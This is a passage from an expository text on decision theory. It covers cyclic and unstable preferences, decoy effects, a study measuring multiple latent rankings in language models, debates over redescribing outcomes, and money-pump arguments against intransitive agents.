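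The newer experiments allow a sharper test, because the same people made the choices and gave the valuations. The experiments fall into 84 groupings, each with one valuation task, several different offers and an average of 815 people. Assuming normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated the average preference behind the choices and the average behind the valuations. The two differed significantly in 77% of the groupings by one statistical method and 82% by another. But the differences had no overall direction, since people were more cautious when choosing in about half the groupings and more cautious when valuing in the other half. They tended to be more cautious when choosing if they compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, and more cautious when valuing if the lottery had three outcomes.

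Noise around stable preferences therefore doesn't seem to explain everything, although the assumption of normal distributions could be wrong instead, since the valuations were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the average. The old belief that people are generally more cautious when they choose looks even more doubtful. However, the newer experiments don't settle what causes the classic reversal, because participants stated one value that would make two options equally good instead of pricing each bet separately. The experiments therefore don't directly test the overpricing of $-bets that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found.

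### A third option as evidence

Noise can also give an agent a reason to let a decoy affect its choice. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, start with three options, A, B and D, whose values are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent that knows nothing else has no reason to choose A over B. Then it learns that B is better than D. Of the six possible orders, three remain, and they are equally likely:

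- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B is better than A in two of the three, so the agent should now choose B, even if it will never choose D.

The full model covers gambles with one probability and one payoff each. The agent makes a noisy estimate of each gamble's expected value. Separately, it compares the probabilities with each other and the payoffs with each other, noting only which is larger. It combines both kinds of information with its knowledge of what gambles are usually like, then picks the gamble with the highest resulting expected value. In simulations, this agent earned more than one that relied on the noisy estimates alone.

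The agent modelled by Howes and colleagues shows the attraction effect. In an experiment by Wedell, one pair of gambles offered an 83% chance of $12 or a 67% chance of $15, each with an expected value of about $10. A decoy with a 78% chance of $10 is worse than the first gamble in both probability and payoff, so it should favour that gamble. A decoy with a 62% chance of $13 should likewise favour the second. In about 20% of such matched pairs, Wedell's subjects chose the gamble favoured by the decoy both times. With three fitted parameters, the model came within about 1.2 percentage points of the human results on average. It also matched a control condition in which the decoy paid less than both gambles and produced no net shift. The same agent shows the compromise effect, which many models of menu-dependent weights have trouble producing.

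The argument assumes that the agent cannot calculate expected values exactly. If it could, the decoy would give it no information and the reversals would disappear. The comparisons must also be at least partly independent of the estimates, because comparisons distorted by the same errors would add no information. The comparisons can be free of errors, and the reversals become rarer as errors in them become more common. Finally, in the environment the agent is used to, high payoffs must not come with low probabilities that almost exactly offset them. In the simulations, the effect fell off quickly once the correlation between payoffs and probabilities went below −0.9.

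The two-thirds chance also assumes that D is drawn at random, just as A and B are. If a shop always adds a D that is worse than B, the fact that B beats D is no evidence that B is good, and the chance that B is better than A returns to one half. Experimenters and shops do pick decoys this way. Following decoys may therefore be a good policy when nobody designed the menu, but a poor one in the experiments where psychologists discovered the effect.

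*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) found that the attraction effect persists when the two original gambles differ in expected value, but disappears when the difference is large. This fits the inference account, since an agent that can already tell which gamble is better doesn't need information from the decoy.

Other researchers think that value itself depends on the context. *Learning What to Want* proposes distinguishing the two views by offering people the original pair again after they have seen the decoy. If the decoy taught them something about a stable preference, they should stick with their new choice, and if value depends on the menu, they should go back to the old one. To support its own view, the paper cites experiments in which context effects keep recurring. But an agent like the one Howes and colleagues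 describe would also go back if it worked out its estimates afresh each time, so going back is evidence only against the idea that the decoy taught people something lasting.

### A rule that cycles and pays

Howes's agent gains by using extra information. According to *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016), an agent can also gain by discarding information, even if its choices then form a cycle. The agent in this paper compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each option, giving only partial weight to the lower value on each attribute.

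The cycle arises with the acts A, B and C, which pay 10, 20 and 30 in different orders, if the three states are treated as attributes and the lower value in each state counts for half. A pays less than B in the first two states and more in the third, so A totals 5 + 10 + 30 = 45 and B totals 20 + 30 + 5 = 55. B therefore beats A, and in the same way A beats C and C beats B. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the regret-averse gambler's and in the same direction as that of people who favour frequent leads.

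In the first experiment, 28 people watched two rapid streams of nine bars each and judged which stream was taller on average, with a bonus for accuracy. Some trials used pairs drawn from three streams with equal averages, each of which was taller than the next in six of the nine comparisons. People chose the more frequent winner 61%, 63% and 62% of the time in the three pairings, so their preferences formed a cycle. Slowing the bars down did not remove the preference for frequent winners.

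Such a rule can improve choices when comparisons are noisy. For example, one job candidate might score 6, 6 and 4 and another 5, 5 and 5. The first leads by 16 to 15 on plain totals, and by 14 to 10 when the lower score on each attribute is halved. If noise with a standard deviation of 4 is added to the difference between the totals, someone who uses the plain scores picks the better candidate 60% of the time, and someone who halves the lower scores does so 84% of the time. But the rule can also favor the worse candidate. A candidate with 8, 4 and 4 beats the one with 5, 5 and 5 by 16 to 15 on plain totals, but loses by 12 to 12.5 after the halving.

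The gain depends on where the noise enters. Tsetsos and colleagues call noise late if it arises while the agent is adding up the values, and early if it affects the values themselves. Without late noise, plain addition is best, and the more early noise there is, the less the agent should discount. Tsetsos and colleagues also assume that the agent can't just amplify both values. Multiplying every score by four would widen the gap between the totals just as much without creating a cycle. They doubt that brains can do this without limit, because of the energy it would take. The gain therefore wouldn't justify cycles in an agent that could amplify its values this way.

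Across four experiments with 93 people, those with higher model estimates of late noise also discounted the lower values more (correlations of 0.52 to 0.81). *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports a similar correlation in a later experiment. People who would benefit more from the rule seem to use it more, though a correlation can't show that this is why they use it.

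### One agent with several rankings

Ana, Bob and Carla each had a consistent ranking of three colours, and majority voting turned the rankings into a cycle. A single agent can produce the same cycle if it uses each ranking a third of the time:

| Ranking in use | Red or blue? | Blue or green? | Green or red? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, blue, green | red | blue | red |
| blue, green, red | blue | blue | green |
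| green, red, blue | red | green | green |
| Overall | red in 2/3 of trials | blue in 2/3 of trials | green in 2/3 of trials |

The totals form a cycle, yet the agent never answers from anything but a transitive ranking.

Because such an agent's answers vary, transitivity has to become a condition on probabilities. Write P(A ≻ B) for the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are both at least one half. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* gives two versions:

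- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A ≻ C) is also at least one half.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A ≻ C) is at least as large as the larger of the other two.

The same paper cites a review that found plenty of evidence that people violate the strong version but little that they violate the weak one. The agent with three rankings violates both, because it chooses red over green only a third of the time.

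An agent with one noisy ranking can't violate even the strong version. In a random utility model of the simplest kind, every option has a fixed score, and the agent adds a fresh error to each score before comparing them. If all the errors are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores, and a wider gap never lowers it. When A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so it is at least as wide as either. (Economists often use "random utility" more broadly, to include agents that switch between rankings.)

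*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used this to test seven open-weight language models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models chose which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each of these four tasks had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

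For every three items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with that in data simulated from the best-fitting single ranking, without assuming a particular shape for the errors. They rejected a single noisy ranking for nearly every combination of model and task, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. With wording and order fixed, the typical shortfall beyond what noise would produce ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to about 9, for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas.

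Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each comparison, it draws one of the rankings at random. It then either tosses a coin or chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores. The effective number of rankings is 1 if a single ranking does all the work and 5 if all five are used equally:

| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
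|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The asterisks mark estimates for which the fitting procedure did not settle down properly.

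People's answers to the same moral dilemmas gave an effective number of 2.6 rankings. The ranking with the most weight, 59%, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first. It is natural to say that these rankings reflect different values, but several rankings can also reflect confusion about facts. For example, Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 puts it third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it uses most.

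Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra rankings were just overfitting by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the answers from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, even though the fitted mixture often contained several rankings there.

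The exact numbers may be off, because on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings reliably but did worse with five, and two of the estimates are close to five. The method also can't distinguish several rankings from one ranking whose errors are correlated across items, and no one has confirmed the rankings by other means, such as reading the models' reasoning. Nor does the mixture explain all the violations. OLMo 3 had one of the largest shortfalls on half-lives, nearly 8 percentage points, but the method fitted it with a single ranking, which can't violate strong stochastic transitivity.

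### Telling a mixture from a true cycle

A regret-averse agent violates strong stochastic transitivity too, so that test can't tell it from an agent with several rankings. A different inequality sometimes can. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. However an agent mixes its rankings, therefore,

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality, which *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* states in an equivalent form. With up to five options, some mixture of rankings fits the choice probabilities if and only if every set of three options satisfies the inequality. The agent with three colour rankings is exactly at the limit, since its three probabilities of 2/3 add up to 2. For a regret-averse gambler who never makes mistakes, the sum is 3, which exceeds the limit.

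Neither the inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The colour agent satisfies the inequality but violates weak stochastic transitivity. An agent that chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only half the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the inequality. Preferences can also be unstable without being cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports this result after applying the inequality to repeated choices among five items.

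Violating the triangle inequality is strong evidence against a mixture, but noise can hide a true cycle, so satisfying the inequality proves little. In the first experiment by Tsetsos and colleagues, the three choice proportions add up to only 1.86, which satisfies the inequality even though the rule they propose compares options cyclically. In a later experiment, 11 of the 21 participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, but only three violated the triangle inequality.

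For choices under risk, experimenters can test this more directly by changing how the options' payoffs line up across states. An agent that switches between several utility functions, but always maximizes expected utility with the one in use, is indifferent among A, B and C because they are the same lottery. Rearranging their payoffs can't create a preference for this agent, but it does for the regret-averse gambler.

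Jokes and moral dilemmas have no payoffs to rearrange, but asking all three questions in one conversation might help distinguish shifting rankings from cyclic preferences. If a language model uses one ranking throughout a conversation, its answers there should be transitive, even if its answers across many conversations form a cycle. If it compares the options cyclically, its answers should form a cycle within a single conversation.

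## Writing the context into the outcome

Unlike an agent that switches between transitive rankings, the regret-averse gambler really does prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But as Loomes and Sugden pointed out, taking A and missing B is different from taking A and missing C. If we count these as different outcomes, no outcome appears in more than one of his comparisons, and his preferences no longer form a cycle. Philosophers call this redescribing the outcomes. It can rescue expected utility theory from almost any counterexample, and critics think the theory then rules out no preferences at all.

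### Regret as part of what he gets

If getting x and missing out on y counts as a single outcome, with the utility M(x, y) from regret theory, the value of taking act X over act Y is

Σ p(s) · M(x(s), y(s))

This is an ordinary expected utility.

For the gambler who squares his gaps, let M be the payoff itself, plus 45 if it beats the missed payoff by 10 and plus 190 if it beats it by 20, or minus the same amounts if it falls short. The choice between A and B then looks like this:

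| Takes | Misses | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | −35 | −25 | 220 | 53.3 |
| B | A | 65 | 75 | −180 | −13.3 |

The other two choices give the same pair of totals. He now has six options to rank rather than three. "A instead of B", "B instead of C" and "C instead of A" are worth 53.3 each and their opposites −13.3 each, so his ranking is transitive and has two levels.

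### The polite guest and the coward

Redescription seems most reasonable when the context plainly matters. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But you take the small apple over the big one, because taking the big one would be rude. Your choices form a cycle, yet you don't seem confused. The cycle disappears once the outcomes include how you treated your friend.

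But Sen himself argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at the objectives, values or norms behind them.

The philosopher John Broome's example is about a man named Maurice, as Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, recounts. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains isn't cowardly in his eyes, only cultured. If we split staying home in two, his ranking is transitive:

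home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home with cowardice

### When any description will do

The same method works for people with no such justification. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about his return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is also on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and his preferences are transitive. This method can remove any cycle, so transitivity no longer rules anything out.

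The decision theorist Howard Raiffa raised the problem in 1968, while discussing a defence of Allais's pattern that treats winning nothing with regret as a different outcome from winning nothing without it. He complained that with such flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin, 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

Baccelli and Mongin add that even a plausible redescription may save an axiom only trivially. Another of Sen's polite guests takes the smaller of two slices of cake, but the middle slice of three. If the outcomes list which slices are left for others, the two menus have no option in common, and independence of irrelevant alternatives holds only because it no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin also mention describing the slices as the largest, the next-to-largest and so on. The axiom still applies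 under this description, and the guest obeys it by taking the next-to-largest slice from both menus.

### Limits on redescription

Broome proposed two equivalent limits. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people draw any distinctions they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Broome's test is whether the difference makes an outcome better or worse. Cowardice makes staying home worse, so Maurice can treat staying home with and without cowardice as two outcomes. Having Volkswagen on the list presumably doesn't make Fiat shares any worse, so Herb can't treat Fiat shares as a different outcome when Volkswagen is listed.

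Gustafsson uses a similar rule, under which outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The two rules disagree if there are outcomes so unlike each other that a rational person could neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Broome's rule would count such outcomes as the same, which seems wrong, while Gustafsson's counts them as different.

Gustafsson's rule also has an awkward case. Suppose you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but you can between one and three. If rationality requires indifference whenever you can't tell two cups apart, the rule counts one lump as the same outcome as two, and two as the same outcome as three, yet one as a different outcome from three. Gustafsson answers that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only one of those cups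 tastes different from the cup with three.

Under either rule, some preferences are irrational on their own. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses "Humean", after David Hume, for someone who denies this. A moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, such as intransitive ones. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If outcomes can be redescribed without limit to include their context, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. But any limit makes it irrational to prefer certain outcomes to others, which a Humean can't accept.

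It is also hard to say which differences should count. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that, if he turns down the mountains, he stays home, watches a documentary about mountains and feels silly. Filipović asks why Herb's hatred of Fiat doesn't justify splitting the outcome if feeling silly does. But if feeling silly doesn't justify it either, Maurice has little reason to follow a rule that ignores something he cares about.

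### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Once the alternative is part of the outcome, some pairs of outcomes can never be offered as a choice. Maurice can't choose between the mountains and staying home with Rome as the only alternative, because offering him the mountains adds another alternative. The philosopher James Dreier called such preferences non-practical and argued that transitivity still constrains them. Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, so transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. He can test whether he does by imagining that staying home wouldn't be cowardly. If he would still go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even after the redescription.

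Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test too, since he may well prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen. Mamou objects that someone can fail the test even though her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou's example is Mauricette, who has Maurice's cycle for a different reason. She loves Rome, but going there when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She fails the test because she prefers the mountains to staying home in any circumstances. Dreier could reply that in her case we should split Rome instead of home, but the test doesn't specify which outcome to split.

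The regret-averse gambler has the same problem on a larger scale. His six options make 15 pairs, and he can face only three of those pairs. His choices between two acts also leave much of M undetermined. Suppose we add 200 to his utility whenever the two payoffs in a state are 10 and 30, whichever he gets. None of these choices changes, because both acts gain equally. But his utility for getting 10 and missing 30 rises from −180 to 20, so he now likes it better than getting 10 and missing 20, which stays at −35.

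If Maurice preferred the mountains to home-when-Rome-was-the-only-alternative, his preferences would be cyclic even under the finer description, but no series of offers could exploit the cycle, because he could never face a choice between those two outcomes. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may rationally care about being a coward, but not about the bare fact that the alternative was Rome. Rationality therefore requires him to be indifferent between home-when-Rome-was-the-only-alternative and home-and-not-being-a-coward, so the two count as the same outcome. And he can face a choice between the mountains and home-and-not-being-a-coward, for instance if he has a sprained ankle that makes staying home sensible rather than cowardly.

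The gambler's case could work the same way if regret is a feeling. "10 when the alternative paid 20" becomes "10 and a pang of a certain strength", and in principle someone could offer him a choice between that and any other outcome, perhaps using a pill that causes the pang. Such choices would also show whether his utility for getting 10 and missing 30 is −180 or 20.

### Taking the agent's description as given

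Mamou thinks that Broome asks decision theory to settle a question outside its scope. When theorists assess a choice, they assume that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can offer three outcomes or four, but he can't claim that both lists are complete. He is irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. Deciding which list is right belongs to a separate theory of how to represent a problem, which Mamou thinks philosophers still have to develop.

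Schwarz's blog post *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* goes further and rejects any substantial limit on redescription. He considers someone who prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference. Under Broome's or Gustafsson's rule, her utility function must assign x and y the same value, so she violates expected utility theory when she pays to get x. Schwarz thinks this misdescribes her, because she is doing what she should, given what she wants. In his view, her desire is at fault, and a theory of how to act on desires isn't the place to criticize it. He regards much of the dispute as verbal, because economists usually define utility over goods and money to predict what consumers will do, while philosophers usually define it over everything a person cares about.

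Schwarz seems right that nothing is wrong with how Herb pursues his aims, if he really does aim to avoid Fiat whenever Volkswagen is on offer. But this leaves open whether that aim is worth having. Transitivity alone can't show that Herb is irrational and Maurice isn't, so anyone who wants to say so must judge what is worth caring about. Broome proposes using that judgment to limit the outcomes, while Schwarz prefers to keep it outside the theory.

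Filipović would give up fine descriptions altogether. He describes outcomes as things people can choose and exchange, such as a week at home, and accepts that reasonable people sometimes have intransitive preferences over them. One advantage is that traders deal in outcomes described this way. A trader can charge Maurice for each swap from the mountains to Rome, from Rome to home, and from home back to the mountains, even if his ranking of finely described outcomes is transitive. Broome considers this unfair because the last offer turns an innocent week at home into a cowardly one, as if the trader had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't.

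### Is regret a reason or a mistake?

Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about what you could have had. He criticizes an agent that turns down a trade only because it once could have had the same thing for free. By then the lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and sunk costs are no reason to choose one thing over another. He admits that this view restricts what people may want, and so goes beyond a purely formal theory.

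The argument also seems to apply to the gambler. When he chooses between A and B, he hasn't lost either yet, but he is planning around a loss that will be sunk by the time he minds it. If he cares about the missed payoff itself, "10 when the alternative paid 20" and "10 when the alternative paid 30" must count as the same outcome, and his preferences cycle again. If he cares about feeling bad, the feeling distinguishes the outcomes, as cowardice does for Maurice, because "10 and feeling awful" is worse than 10 even if the feeling is foolish.

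We could tell which kind of gambler he is by giving him a pill that prevents regret. If he minds only the feeling, he should then be indifferent among A, B and C. If he still prefers A to B, he cares about the miss itself. Similarly, if owning Fiat shares would make Herb miserable for years, that misery is part of the outcome of buying them. But Filipović stipulates that Herb cares only about his return, so his hatred affects his ranking even though avoiding it is not one of his aims.

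Redescription does less to defend salience theory's local thinker as coherent, because the contrast that catches her attention need not make her any better or worse off. According to Filipović, Broome rejects redescription where a comparison only brings different considerations to mind and doesn't change how good the outcome is.

Even a real feeling doesn't justify every redescription. Defenders of Allais's pattern describe drawing ticket 1 with the risky option as "nothing, with regret" in the first choice. In the second choice, where most tickets pay nothing anyway, they describe it as "nothing, without regret". Baccelli and Mongin point out that theories of regret don't support these labels, because if one ticket decides both options, the missed sum is the same in both choices. A theory of disappointment, which compares a payoff with what the same option might have paid on other tickets,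 produces Allais's pattern, but it violates the sure-thing principle that the labels were supposed to preserve. Redescription therefore has content if its defenders have to specify what the feeling is and when it occurs.

### An agent that feels nothing

Suppose a computer program chooses between bets by the gambler's formula but feels nothing. Then "10 when the alternative paid 20" differs from "10 when the alternative paid 30" only in what the program turned down. Gustafsson's rule counts these as the same outcome, which makes the program's preferences cyclic and irrational. On Schwarz's view, the program maximizes expected utility and has an odd goal. Neither author can defend that goal as Loomes and Sugden defended regret, by comparing it to avoiding a headache, because the program has no unpleasant feeling to avoid.

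An agent without feelings can still have good reasons to take the rejected option into account. If a robot takes the small apple, its host gets the bigger one. A program that manages a fund may lose clients when a rival fund does better, and it could reasonably give extra weight to large shortfalls if those drive away disproportionately many clients. In both cases the rejected option changes something in the world that the agent's designers could write into the outcome without mentioning regret. If A, B and C are just three bets and nobody else is affected, the designers have no such change to write in.

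## Can these agents be money-pumped?

Suppose the gambler who squares his gaps holds act A. A single draw will decide what A, B and C pay, and he learns the result only after all trading has ended. He prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, each by a score of 200. How he handles a series of offers determines whether a trader can make him pay for A, which he could have kept for free.

### One offer at a time

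Suppose the trader offers him C in exchange for A and a fee of f. With C he would be ahead by 20 − f in the first state and behind by 10 + f in each of the others, so the swap scores

(20 − f)² − 2(10 + f)² = 200 − 80f − f²

This is positive as long as f is below about 2.43. The swaps from C to B and from B to A have the same gaps in different states, so he will pay up to 2.43 for those as well. At a fee of 2 each swap scores +36, and if he looks at one offer at a time he accepts all three:

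| Holding | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| C, having paid 2 | 28 | 8 | 18 |
| B, having paid 4 | 16 | 26 | 6 |
| A, having paid 6 | 4 | 14 | 24 |

He has A again and is 6 poorer in every state. The local thinker of salience theory, with δ = 0.7, accepts the same three swaps at the same fee. Because of the fee, Bordalo and colleagues' exemption for rearranged bets does not cover these swaps.

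### Looking ahead

If the gambler knows all three offers in advance, he can use foresight, which means predicting his own later choices by reasoning backward from the last one. At the third offer, he would swap B minus 4 for A minus 6. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A minus 6, and he would rather keep C minus 2, by a score of 504. So the first offer is a choice between C minus 2 and A. He prefers C minus 2, by 36, so he accepts the first offer and declines the second. He has paid 2 for a swap he wanted and could not have had for free.

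Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that this defence fails against a persistent trader. The trader makes exactly three offers, and if the gambler refuses one, the trader makes it again. With a fee of 2 for every swap, the gambler reasons as follows:

- If he accepts the first offer, the second is a choice between A minus 6 (accept, then accept the third) and B minus 4 (refuse, then accept the same offer when it comes again). He prefers A minus 6.
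- If he refuses the first offer, it comes again. Accepting it then leads to B minus 4, and refusing it leads to C minus 2. He prefers B minus 4.
- The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus 6 and B minus 4, and he accepts it.

He loses 6, just like the gambler who never looked ahead, though he saw the whole thing coming.

This argument has a gap because it requires the gambler to trust his own later reasoning even at points he could reach only by making a mistake. Rabinowicz thought that his short series of offers avoided the problem. Dougherty (2014) points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that it does not, because the gambler sees the first offer a second time only if he refused it the first time, which was a mistake according to backward reasoning. Someone who has made one mistake might expect to make another. Gustafsson gives an example in which the agent expects mistakes only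 after earlier mistakes, and this is enough to make refusing the first offer the right choice.

### Paying at once

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, closed the gap with a different series of offers, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The gambler holds A. The trader offers him A minus 2, then B, then C, and trading ends as soon as he accepts something. If he refuses all three offers, he keeps A and pays nothing. Reading from the last offer to the first:

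| Offer | If he accepts | What he expects if he refuses | Score for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | +200 |
| Second | B | C | +200 |
| First | A minus 2 | B | +36 |

So he pays 2 at once for the act he already holds.

Every choice that backward reasoning recommends here ends the trading, so we can weaken the assumption and require the gambler to reason well, and trust himself to do so, only at points he can reach without a mistake. Suppose he could reach the third offer without a mistake. He would take C there, and he would know this at the second offer. Refusing B would then be a mistake, because he would get C, which he likes less. This contradicts the supposition. Now suppose he could reach the second offer without a mistake. He would take B there, since going further would be a mistake. But then refusing the first offer would get him B instead of A minus 2, which is again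 a mistake. He therefore accepts the first offer.

The trader can charge more by adding offers at the start. If A minus 8, B minus 6 and C minus 4 come before the original three, each beats the next by 36, so the gambler pays 8 immediately. Every three further offers cost him another 6, so about half a million offers would cost him a million. Gustafsson describes a pump of this kind that takes over $1,000,000, though he thinks any payment is enough to show that something is wrong with the preferences.

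Dougherty's argument does not rely on predictions. The gambler starts with one each of A, B and C, which together pay 60 in every state. He is then offered each of the three swaps once, at a price of 2 each. Whatever he does about the other two offers, accepting a swap changes his payoffs by the same gaps as before and scores +36. So he accepts all three, and ends up with one of each act again but only 54 in every state. He would rather have refused all three, even though he preferred accepting each offer to refusing it.

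This pump works in fewer cases because it has two requirements. First, the agent's preference between two acts must stay the same whatever else he holds. This gambler meets that requirement because his choiceless utility is money, but a regret-averse agent with a curved utility function might not. Second, the agent's choices must not influence each other. If accepting the first swap would cause him to accept the others, and refusing it would cause him to refuse them, he should refuse it.

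### Is paying up front a fault?

One might defend the gambler who pays 2, since he can't make his later self refuse C. He can't count on keeping A for free, so A minus 2 is the best he can get. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the gambler's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves, because their cyclic structure is why the gambler can't rely on his later self.

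The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a policy of self-regulation instead, under which an agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full list of plans. Nobody would choose A minus 2 from a list that includes A, so the gambler refuses it. Gustafsson answers that the argument by contradiction applies to such an agent too. If refusing the first offer leads to B, and the agent prefers A minus 2 to B, the policy requires it to do what it likes less.

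The gambler may also never meet such a trader. Gustafsson thinks this makes no difference, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. On this view, preferences that would force a mistake in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. This is a reasonable view of rationality, but it doesn't show that an agent with cyclic preferences will actually lose money, since the agent loses nothing if it never faces the right series of offers.

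Another objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much, because even an expected-utility maximizer seems open to a sure loss. In one example, an agent receives an endless series of offers, each adding more money, but an agent who accepts all of them must return everything and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth taking, yet taking them all is a loss. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require accepting every offer, because an agent who foresaw doing so would refuse the first. It is still unclear where the agent should stop, since more money is available at any stopping point. He therefore counts paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not merely passing up a sure gain.

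### Choosing from the whole set

Loomes and Sugden answered the money-pump objection in their 1987 paper on the general form of regret theory. On their view, preferences between pairs don't determine what someone will choose from a larger set, because someone who takes A from a set of A, B and C can regret missing both B and C. They showed that under their version of the theory, an agent with cyclic pairwise preferences doesn't keep trading around the cycle forever, and no trader can bankrupt him with a money pump.

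A very simple rule is enough to illustrate how this can work. The gambler adds up each option's scores against all the others on the list and takes the option with the highest total:

| Option | A, B and C on the list | A minus 2 added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +12 |
| B | 0 | −36 |
| C | 0 | +356 |
| A minus 2 | | −332 |

The Upfront Money Pump can end in any of the four ways in the last column. A minus 2 has the lowest total, so he refuses it, and after that nobody asks him to pay. But he violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three acts on the list he had no reason to favour C, and adding A minus 2, which he would never take, makes C the clear winner. Anyone who can add options to the list can steer his choice. Adding B minus 2 would make him choose A, and adding C minus 2 would make him choose B.

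This weakness disappears if we measure regret from the best payoff that any available option would have given in that state, as *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) does. A falls short of the best by 20, 10 and 0, so its regret is 500 if we square the shortfalls and add them. B and C also get 500. Adding A minus 2 changes none of these numbers, since it isn't the best option in any state, and its own regret is 632, so a worthless option like this can no longer tip the choice. Between two options, this measure gives the same choices as the original formula. It still violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because C beats A when they are the only two options but ties with it when B is available.

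Neither rule protects the gambler if, at every step, he makes a new list of only the outcomes he can still reach. If the trader repeats the first series of offers, from A to C to B to A, but now charges only for the last swap, the gambler can end with A, C, B or A minus 2. Using the simple totals, he aims for C and accepts the first swap. Once he has given A away, his new list has totals of 164 for B, 156 for C and −320 for A minus 2, so he swaps C for B. He then has to choose between B and A minus 2, and he prefers A minus 2 by 36. He has chosen from all the available outcomes at every step and has still paid 2 to get A back.

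He would have been safe if he had kept A on the list after trading it away. The totals would have stayed at +356 for C and −36 for B, and he would have stopped at C. Halpern and Leung prove a general result of this kind for agents who minimize their worst-case regret. If such an agent keeps forgone options on the list and learns nothing new along the way, its preferences never reverse between planning and acting, because each plan's score stays the same. Their example is a student who keeps promising to start studying tomorrow, and who would stop procrastinating if she kept in mind the plans she has already let go. If the agent does learn something new, keeping forgone options on the list is still necessary to prevent reversals, but it is no longer enough.

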